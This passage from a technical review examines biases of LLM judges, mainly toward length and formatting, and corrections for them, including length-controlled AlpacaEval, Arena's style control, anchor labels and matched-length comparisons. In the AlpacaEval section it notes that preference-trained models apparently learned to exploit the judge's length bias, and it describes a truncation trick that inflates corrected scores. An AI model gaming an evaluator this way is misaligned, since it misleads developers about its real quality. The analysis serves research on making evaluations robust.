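| Rewritten, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |

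They conclude that longer responses don't fully explain the increase, because the error rate stays above its original level after the cut. But the cut removes about 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral, so length could still be the main cause. The test doesn't prove this, though, because cutting off the end of a response also makes it less convincing in other ways. A fairer test would have the teacher write the biased response at the original length.

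The search is more useful for suggesting possible biases than for confirming them. The teacher infers each bias from the judge's explanation, and a judge can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. A developer could test the most promising biases on the list with edited pairs.

### False alarms

BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all. If a rewrite has no real effect, the rate will still rise by chance about half the time, so the program would accept roughly 10 out of 20 harmless features.

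In the detailed results for Qwen3 8B, the program probably accepted "moral licensing" by chance. It accepted the feature because the error rate was 37.1% with the rewritten responses and 36.7% with the originals, a difference of two or three pairs. But the program remeasured the error rate on the original responses in each round, and in the last two rounds it was also 37.1%, a baseline against which "moral licensing" would have failed.

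A small rise can also come from rewrites that accidentally correct the wrong answer. When Lai and colleagues checked samples of the pairs with another model, the two responses gave equivalent answers in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the rise for moral licensing. Most of the other findings for Qwen3 8B are safer, because 12 of its 14 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points. Even those rises might come from length or from the teacher's rewriting in general. A control group of rewrites that don't appeal to any bias would show whether they do.

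A developer who tests 20 harmless features at a 5% significance threshold should expect one false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) lowers that chance to about 5% but makes small real effects harder to detect. The number of tests has to include features that the developer tried and dropped.

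Another option is to look for features in half of the pairs and use the other half to retest any that pass. Of 20 harmless features, about one would pass a 5% test the first time, and it would have a 5% chance of passing again. BiasScope's rule would let about 10 through the first time and 5 the second, so fresh data cannot make up for such a lenient rule.

When a feature passes these tests, a developer still needs to compare the judge's preference for it with people's, which takes more pairs than Soumik's 30. Suppose people choose markdown 57% of the time and a judge chooses it 74% of the time. The developer would need about 120 pairs, each labelled by one person and the judge, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At AlpacaFarm's rate of $300 per 1,000 labels, the human labels would cost about $36.

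## Adjusting for a correlate by regression, and when the data allow it

When a developer knows that length sways a judge, the easiest correction is to adjust the judge's labels afterwards. The developer uses a regression to estimate how much length added to each response's chances of being preferred, then removes that part. This needs no new labels, and two widely used leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, adopted it in 2024. But the developer has to assume something about how length and quality are related, and cannot use comparisons between responses to check whether the assumption is true.

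### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what win rate a model would get if its responses were as long as the reference model's. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

log-odds of the new model winning = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the new model's overall lead over the reference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, ΔL is the length of the new model's response minus the length of the reference's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. In the instruction term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the reference model, and the factor in front of it measures how much that difficulty affects the new model's chances.

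To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds for each instruction into a probability, and averages the probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the new response is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The tanh of 1 is 0.76, so length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to the log-odds. The log-odds are then 0.21, and the new model wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and it wins 40% of the time. The judge slightly prefers the new model's responses, but in this regression, their length accounts for that preference.

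The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. With φ at 0.8, the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.61 to the log-odds and the second adds only another 0.16. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. Without tanh, a response with ten standard deviations of extra length would gain 8 in log-odds, and a few such responses could dominate the fit.

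Since tanh(−t) equals −tanh(t), swapping the two models flips the sign of every term. The two models' win rates against each other therefore add up to 100%, and the reference scores exactly 50% against itself. Dividing a win rate by response length would preserve neither property.

The instruction term accounts for the reference model being better at some tasks than at others. In the example, an instruction that is hard for the reference might add 0.5 to the log-odds, raising the length-controlled probability from 40% to 52%. An easy one might subtract 0.5 and lower it to 29%. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise and helps prevent wins that are due to the reference's weakness at a task from being attributed to length.

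The program estimates γ_x once, from a regression over all the models on the leaderboard. For each new model, it then estimates only three numbers (the model term, φ and the factor on γ_x) from that model's 805 labels. Adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

### What the correction changed

To see whether a developer could still raise a model's score by making it wordier, Dubois and colleagues prompted six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These were the win rates, in percent:

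| Model | Concise to detailed, uncorrected | Concise to detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but less well for the other models. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its win rate by 12 points, compared with 15 before the correction. On the log-odds scale, which makes low and high win rates easier to compare, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank by 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and by about 42% for both Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, but grew slightly for Alpaca. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out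 something useful.

The ranking of models also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If no models tied, that corresponds to the typical gap between a model's two ranks falling from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The p-value for the improvement is 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

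Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the reference's, moved up 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models trained on preference labels fell by eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that we would expect this drop if those models had learned to exploit AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers.

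### A guard against truncated answers

A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts 95% of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only the best 5%, which are about as long as the reference's answers. The intact answers win half the time and the stubs win 1% of the time, so the raw win rate is 3.5%. But a model term of 0 and a length effect of −4.6 for the stubs fit both results perfectly. The regression would attribute the losses to length, and the length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

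When Dubois and colleagues tried a version of this on GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on the size of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model term as far as possible and to length only for the rest. This lowered the truncated answers' length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and they saw no noticeable effect on models whose outputs had not been manipulated. A stronger penalty would lower that win rate further but would also leave more of the length bias in other models' scores.

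"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the reference's and its win rate on those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating |
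|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version is easy to cheat because the longer answers count for half of the score, however few there are. Length normalisation resists truncation better than the regression does, but the regression does better in the other two columns and still gives a proper win rate.

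### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, which now calls itself Arena, had a similar problem with human voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes how it added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression behind its ranking: the length of the answer and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. If z stands for the differences in these features between answers A and B, the model is:

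log-odds of A winning = β_A − β_B + γ · z

The β values are the models' scores, and γ holds one coefficient per feature, shared by all models. AlpacaEval instead gives each model its own length coefficient.

The two leaderboards also measure length differently. Arena divides the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths before normalising it. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both pairs as differing by 20. Arena's version seems closer to what a reader would notice.

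These were the coefficients, depending on which features the regression included:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival gets 56% of the votes. The list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, or for something correlated with length.

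When the regression adjusted for all four features, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The announcement also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model stays 6th in its overall table and rose by one place on hard prompts. The choice of features matters a lot for some models. Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th with adjustment only for length and 8th with adjustment only for markdown.

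Since the votes come from people, style control removes one of the voters' own preferences and makes the adjusted ranking a poorer guide to which model users will like. The Arena ranking of early 2024 had no style control, so it still reflected the voters' preference for length. AlpacaEval's correction brought its results closer to that ranking, with a correlation of 0.98, so the judge's preference for length was probably stronger than the voters', at least among models that had learned to exploit it.

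Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. In raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. In those conversations, a harsh tone is part of following the instruction, so adjusting for tone would penalise the model that did as asked.

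Arena still uses style control. The 2026 version of its *FAQ* gives it as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, which makes extra features easy to add. LMArena's open-source program, *Arena-Rank*, computes the rankings with and without style features. But the method doesn't suit every kind of task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking of web-search models went back to plain Bradley–Terry in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

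In May 2026, Arena added two more features to its regression for votes from a new source, battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters there favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The regression can estimate both effects because the same model appears on both sides, and follows turns written by its own company's models in some battles and by other companies' models in others. This doesn't work for a feature that never varies for the thing being scored.

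### Why a fixed feature is inseparable from quality

Many uses of a judge, such as picking the best of 30 candidates or choosing training data, need scores for individual responses. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues prove that adding a length term cannot correct these scores when the only data are comparisons.

Give each response i its own quality θ_i and a feature x_i, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. Let c be the judge's preference for the feature, and κ the position term, which random order makes estimable. When A comes first, the log-odds of A winning are θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ. Now pick any number δ, add δx_i to every response's quality, and lower c by δ:

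(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) + κ
= θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison keeps exactly the same probability. Different values of c come with different qualities but fit any set of labels equally well. Here are three responses under three values of c:

| Response | Feature | Quality if c = 1 | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = −1 | Quality plus effect of feature |
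|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In all three cases, responses 1 and 2 each win half of their comparisons with each other and 73% of their comparisons with response 3. Response 1 is the best if c is 1, response 2 is the best if c is −1, and the two tie for first place if c is 0. More labels would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the columns. We can safely conclude only that response 2 beats response 3 by 1, because those two have the same feature value.

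Xu and colleagues confirmed this on verdicts from four open-weight judges. They moved c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted everything else each time, and measured in nats how much worse the fit became. A loss of 1 nat makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times less probable. The loss was 0.0000 nats for all 48 sets of responses, and it stayed there when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. They acknowledge that statisticians have known about this kind of problem in other settings for decades. Their new result is that it also applies to a common way of correcting judges.

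A program that fits this model will nevertheless return a single value of c if it has a prior, meaning a built-in preference for values near zero. If φ_i is now response i's quality plus the effect of its feature (the last column of the table), the program's estimate with the settings in the paper is:

c = Σ(φ_i − φ̄)(x_i − x̄) / (Σ(x_i − x̄)² + 0.1)

φ̄ and x̄ are averages over the responses. The numerator measures how far apparent quality and the feature rise together, and the formula attributes that shared part to the judge's bias. In effect, it assumes that true quality has nothing to do with the feature.

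For the three responses, the formula gives c = −0.33 / 0.77, or about −0.43. Suppose the true value is 1, so that response 1 is the best. The program would conclude that the judge dislikes the feature, raise the quality of response 2 to 2.43, and rank it first, even though responses 1 and 2 were tied before the correction. This error occurs because the responses with the feature happen to be worse, which is unlikely under the prior.

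### What AlpacaEval assumes instead

The proof doesn't apply to AlpacaEval, because AlpacaEval gives each model one quality score for all 805 instructions, plus the instruction term, rather than a separate score for each response. The length of a model's answers varies between instructions, so the regression can compare the instructions on which the model wrote relatively long answers with those on which it wrote short ones. If every response had its own score, there would be 805 scores to estimate from 805 labels, and any value of φ would fit.

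The adjustment assumes that, once the regression has allowed for the instruction's difficulty, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, even if the judge prefers them. The estimate fails if a model writes longer answers on the instructions where it does better. Suppose a judge ignores length. A model's log-odds against the reference are 1 on half of the instructions (a 73% win rate) and 0 on the other half (50%), so it wins 62% overall. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's on the first half and equally long on the second, a model term of 0 and a φ of 1.31 fit the results perfectly. The length-controlled win rate is then 50%, so the adjustment removes 12 points that came from better answers.

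Conversely, a model's win rate could rise from 62% to 73% if it writes long answers where it is weak and short ones where it is strong, again with a judge that ignores length. Because all models share γ_x, the instruction term prevents these errors only if other models also do well on the same instructions, and it can't account for a strength peculiar to one model. The truncation attack is an extreme case of the same failure, in which the developer deliberately makes the bad answers short.

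Arena relies on a similar assumption, and LMSYS gives an example of how it can fail. When a model works through a reasoning question step by step, its answer becomes both longer and more likely to be correct. The regression cannot separate the two effects, so it will attribute some of the benefit of reasoning to style.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that the same regression could handle other biases, such as a preference for lists or self-preference, with added terms. The use of lists varies from one response to the next, so it raises no new difficulty. Self-preference is harder to adjust for because, with a single judge, either all of a model's responses come from the judge's own model or none do. The model's score and the self-preference term would then be as inseparable as θ and c are for individual responses.

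### Where the correction helped

To find out when the usual correction works, Xu and colleagues built answers of known quality to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer had six statements from a list of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the answers were terse. In the rest, every statement came with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Each pool had 30 answers, exactly five of them fully correct, and the score was the share of those five that ended up in the judge's top five.

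These are the results for nine of the 15 judges:

| Judge | Pools | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
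| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction helped five cheap judges that could distinguish true from false but were biased toward elaboration. Of these five, only Llama and Qwen had enough pools to be tested individually, and both gains were significant. The correction made no difference to the strongest judges, which already found all five answers, though a small bias could have gone unnoticed with so few pools.

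The cheap judges gained because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality, as the prior assumes. Even under these conditions, the correction makes results worse when there is no bias to remove. It lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge that had no preference for elaboration, and Claude Haiku's result may be a real example of this effect.

A simpler method, which removes the part of each response's score that length predicts, did as well as the full model on the five biased judges (0.85 for both). Judging every pair in both orders and taking a vote left the average at 0.61, the same as no correction, as expected when a preference depends on the response itself rather than its position in the pair.

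The researchers used elaboration rather than length as the feature because the judges treated elaboration and padding differently. In pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborate version, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A regression on word count adjusts both kinds of answer equally, so it would take too little from the elaborate answer and lower the padded one further.

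The paper also proposes a rule for choosing which pairs to compare, focusing on responses near the cutoff for the top five. With this rule and the correction, GPT-4o-mini found 89% of the best answers for about 1.4 cents, while GPT-5.1 found 93% for 28 cents. But GPT-4o-mini reached 89% at the best stopping point, after roughly 200 comparisons. With all 870, it found only 76%, and a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop.

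The researchers tested the regression on LLMBar, whose responses they had not written. In Neighbor, one of its adversarial subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response in 40% of pairs, although the longer response was better in only 13%. Adjusting for length and formatting raised agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86%. In another adversarial subset, agreement rose from 63% to 80%. On the ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response about as often as it was the better one, agreement hardly changed, from 94% to 93%.

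This regression was fitted to some of the correct labels and then predicted the rest, so it doesn't contradict the proof, which is about comparisons without such labels. The improvement is also less remarkable than it looks, because a regression could reach 86% by always picking the shorter response, without using the judge's output. If the longer response is better in only 13% of the Neighbor pairs, that rule would be right on about 87% of them.

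### Where it hurt

On two other collections, the correction made the ranking worse. SummEval contains machine-written news summaries with quality scores from people, and its longer summaries tend to have higher scores. Adjusting for length lowered the share of the best summaries the method found, from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the share of the best answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

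The SummEval result is a stronger warning than the Nectar result because its standard comes from human judgments. Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. A correction that removed a real length bias would look like a failure on Nectar because the rankings share that bias.

Xu and colleagues used simulations to test how much real correlation between quality and the feature the method can tolerate. The benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose, and in their main setting it became negative at about 0.45. Developers can't use that figure as a threshold, because it ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mostly on the number of responses and the strength of the bias, and they know neither the strength of the bias nor the correlation. Correcting a strong bias brings a larger benefit, so the method can remove some real quality and still help overall.

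### Checking the correction with anchor labels

A few trusted anchor labels can resolve ambiguities that the judge's comparisons cannot. In the example with three responses, the gap in quality between responses 1 and 2 is c. If people say that response 1 is better, c must be positive, which rules out the columns where c is 0 or −1. A label for responses 2 and 3 would not help, because their gap is 1 whatever c is. Anchor labels are therefore most informative on pairs that differ in the suspect feature.

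Xu and colleagues use anchor labels to decide whether to apply the correction, without trying to estimate c. The developer ranks the responses with and without the correction and checks both rankings against the anchors. Under the rule they describe, the correction is switched on if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the plain one. They must have used a stricter rule in practice, because two rankings would often tie on five labels, yet their results show very few wrong approvals.

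They tested the rule by drawing anchors 100 times for each of 60 pools. With five anchors, it approved a harmful correction in two of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, but draws from the same pool are not independent, so it is safer to say that none of the 60 pools failed, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

The rule is so cautious that it loses much of the correction's benefit. On pools where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% of the time with 40. With 40 anchors, the average score on these pools was 0.76, compared with about 0.61 for no correction and 0.85 for always correcting.

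Forty anchors cost about 14 cents if a strong judge provides the labels, ten times as much as running the cheap judge on one pool. Human labels would cost $12 at AlpacaFarm's rate. A developer can spread the cost by reusing the decision for other pools of the same kind, as long as the relationship between length and quality stays the same. Human labels are worth the extra money if the developer suspects at all that the strong judge is also biased towards elaboration, because its labels would then favour the uncorrected ranking and the rule would leave the bias in place.

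### Rendering the same content in two ways

The other remedy changes what the judge compares. The developer writes each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and gives both versions the same quality score. When the judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel:

log-odds of the elaborate version when it comes first = c + κ

log-odds of the elaborate version when it comes second = −κ + c

If the judge picks the elaborate version 88% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2 and 1. Averaging them cancels κ, as before, and gives c = 1.5. The developer can then subtract 1.5 from the apparent quality of every elaborate response, including those in comparisons between different answers.

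The proof no longer applies, because adding δx_i to the quality would now give two versions of the same answer different scores, which the model rules out. Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts in two ways, once with a separate score for each version and once with a shared score. This is how much the fit worsened, in nats, over a range of values for c:

| Number of answers, each in two versions | Separate scores | Shared scores |
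|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

With shared scores, more comparisons make the estimate of c more precise, but a prior on quality can still distort it. With 40 answers, a weak prior moved the estimate by 0.09 on average and a strong one by 0.66, so a developer should keep the prior weak. Unlike the earlier problem, this distortion shrinks as the data grow.

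The method depends on the two versions being equally good. The researchers could guarantee this because they wrote the extra clauses to be empty. A developer who asks a language model to expand ordinary answers can't guarantee it, so c will also include the value of any useful additions.

A developer also can't assume that the c from these pairs applies to natural responses. A judge that favours empty but confident clauses about the Moon may react differently to a long piece of code. If the judge is meant to imitate readers, the developer has to show the same pairs to people and subtract only the difference between the judge's c and theirs.

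## Changing the prompt, the responses or the judge

A length-controlled win rate corrects a model's total score but doesn't change the judge's individual labels. That is enough for a leaderboard, but a reward model is trained on the labels, so if the judge chose the longer response too often, the reward model learns to reward length. A developer who wants training data has to reduce the bias before the judge gives its labels, by changing the judging prompt, the responses or the judge.

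A lower bias score doesn't prove that changing the prompt, the responses or the judge has worked. The judge's labels may agree with human labels no more often than before, or the judge may have acquired a different bias.

### Warning the judge or having it check itself

The simplest remedy is a line in the prompt warning the judge about a particular bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias-aware prompting and compares it with self-debiasing, in which the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether a named bias influenced the verdict, and then decides again.

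They tested seven biases on about 500 examples each. For three of these, they had a language model add fabricated citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to the wrong answers and keep the correct answers plain or hesitant. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for three of the seven biases:

| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
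| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
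| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

The warning helped a lot against fabricated citations but had no clear effect on length or formatting. Across all seven biases, it raised the score in 13 of 21 cases and lowered it in seven, although Yin and colleagues describe its improvements as consistent. Self-debiasing raised the score in 20 of 21 cases.

Citation bias is the only bias for which the warning worked better than self-debiasing with every judge. Claude initially got 106 of these pairs wrong, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing 28. In its analysis, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

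A developer may not know which bias to name. When the researchers asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, accuracy on the length pairs was 94.8%, hardly better than with no check. Giving it definitions of all seven biases raised accuracy to 97.8%, so listing the known biases seems to work almost as well as naming the right one. For position and emotional tone, asking about any bias worked as well as asking about the specific one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having the judge decide twice. The researchers could test this by asking it to reconsider without mentioning bias.

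The larger problem is that these scores can't reveal overcorrection. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn to penalise genuine sources too. The study also doesn't measure whether the labels came closer to people's preferences.

### Rubrics, reasoning and both orders

Soumik did compare remedies by their agreement with people. In *Judging the Judges*, five judges labelled 400 pairs from MT-Bench with a minimal prompt and with several alternatives. One alternative adds a rubric of five criteria, and another asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A third uses the minimal prompt in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The combined strategy does all three. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human label:

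| Judge | Minimal | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |

The combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did best when they judged each pair in both orders without the other strategies, but their gains of 1.5 and 0.7 points are too small to distinguish from chance.

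The paper is inconsistent about how many effects survive correction for its 20 comparisons, giving three in some places and two in others. It uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash survive whether the p-values come from McNemar's test or from a regression that allows for some pairs being harder than others. Claude's gain from reasoning alone needs a p-value below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. Its p-value is 0.0009 in the regression but 0.004 in McNemar's test, so three effects survive under the regression and two under McNemar's test. Llama's gain doesn't survive under either.

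Some of the improvement may come from ties. People declared a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, and a judge's verdict counts as correct only if it matches theirs exactly. Gemini Flash declared 17 ties with the minimal prompt and 65 with the combined strategy, so it had more chances to match the human ties. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one response is always better, judging in both orders lowered every judge's score by 1.5 to 11 points. The combined strategy lowered Llama's score from 66.5% to 53.5%.

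Claude's gain must have another source, because the combined strategy cut its ties from 98 to 50. Reasoning alone raised Claude's score on LLMBar by 13 points, which is good evidence that it benefits from reasoning before it judges.

Developers usually drop tied pairs when they train a reward model on A and B labels, so any gain from matching people's ties is lost. The accuracy of the remaining labels matters instead, and the overall agreement figures don't show it.

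The judges' biases did not fall along with their errors. Under the combined strategy, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on Soumik's bias score, and Gemini Pro's stayed about the same. The score for preferring padded answers rose in four of the five judges. Claude's went from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28, so both may have acquired a preference for padding that they had not shown before. Each score comes from only 50 pairs, but GPT-4o's rose almost as much with reasoning alone (+0.26), so chance is a less likely explanation. The rubric's criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which might also encourage a judge to reward length.

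Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. A developer producing training labels might reasonably prefer reasoning alone to the combined strategy, even though agreement is lower, because a consistent preference for padding harms training more than random errors do.

### Matching the lengths

A judge can't prefer the longer response if both are the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to AlpacaEval, which normally compares every model with one fixed set of reference answers. The paper's version, AdapAlpaca, compares each new answer with a reference answer in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000.

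They tested it on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different prompts, with both people and a GPT-4 judge choosing between each answer and the reference. These are the win rates in percent:

| Answers | People, fixed reference | Judge, fixed reference | Length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
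| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The judge's win rates differed from people's by about 1 point with matched lengths and about 4 points with the fixed reference. Length-controlled win rates differ from people's votes on the matched answers by about 2 to 10 points, so AdapAlpaca does better. Hu and colleagues report a gap of up to 24 points and conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable, but they used people's votes on answers of different lengths. The votes on matched answers are a fairer comparison, because the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal.

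A developer needs to know whether the judge and people chose the same responses before relying on its training labels, and similar win rates don't guarantee that they did. The length ranges are also wide enough that a 40-word answer could face a 190-word reference, which may be why the concise answers won only 29.6% of human votes against references from the same model.

Because it matches lengths, AdapAlpaca measures whether an answer is good for its length. A model that writes 900 words where 100 would do is compared with references of 800 to 1,000 words, so it isn't penalised for rambling. A developer who cares about concision has to measure that separately.

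Length matching can show how much of a training method's apparent gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lengthened the average answer from about 190 words to 275. DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points with the fixed reference and by 3.2 to 7.0 points with matched lengths. Matching reduced the gain by a third to a half on the log-odds scale.

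For training a reward model, a developer could keep only pairs of similar length. Suppose the model scores a response as r + wx, where x is its length and r is everything else. The labels depend only on the difference between two scores:

(r_A + wx_A) − (r_B + wx_B) = r_A − r_B when x_A = x_B

Every value of w fits these labels equally well, so training on them can't make the model favour length or remove a preference for length it already has. Hu and colleagues had ten existing reward models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. People preferred the detailed answers too, so the order isn't necessarily wrong, but further training on matched pairs would do little to correct any excessive preference for length.

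### Giving both responses the same format

Soumik recommends giving the two responses the same format before the judge compares them, but does not test whether this raises the judge's agreement with people. A program could delete the markdown symbols from both responses, or a language model could rewrite both in the same style.

Deleting markdown takes little effort and doesn't change the words, but sometimes the format is part of the task. If a user asks for a table and only one response contains one, deleting the markup hides the most important difference between the responses. A developer would have to exempt prompts with such instructions, as well as code, where even indentation can affect what the program does.

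Rewriting a response to change its format can also change its quality. In an example from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a language model was supposed to add attractive formatting to the weaker reply to "I want to argue with you". Instead, it wrote a well-organised guide to debating that was better than the other response. An automatic check removed that pair, but in a sample of 16 pairs that had passed such a check, human annotators found two in which the new formatting had changed which response was better.

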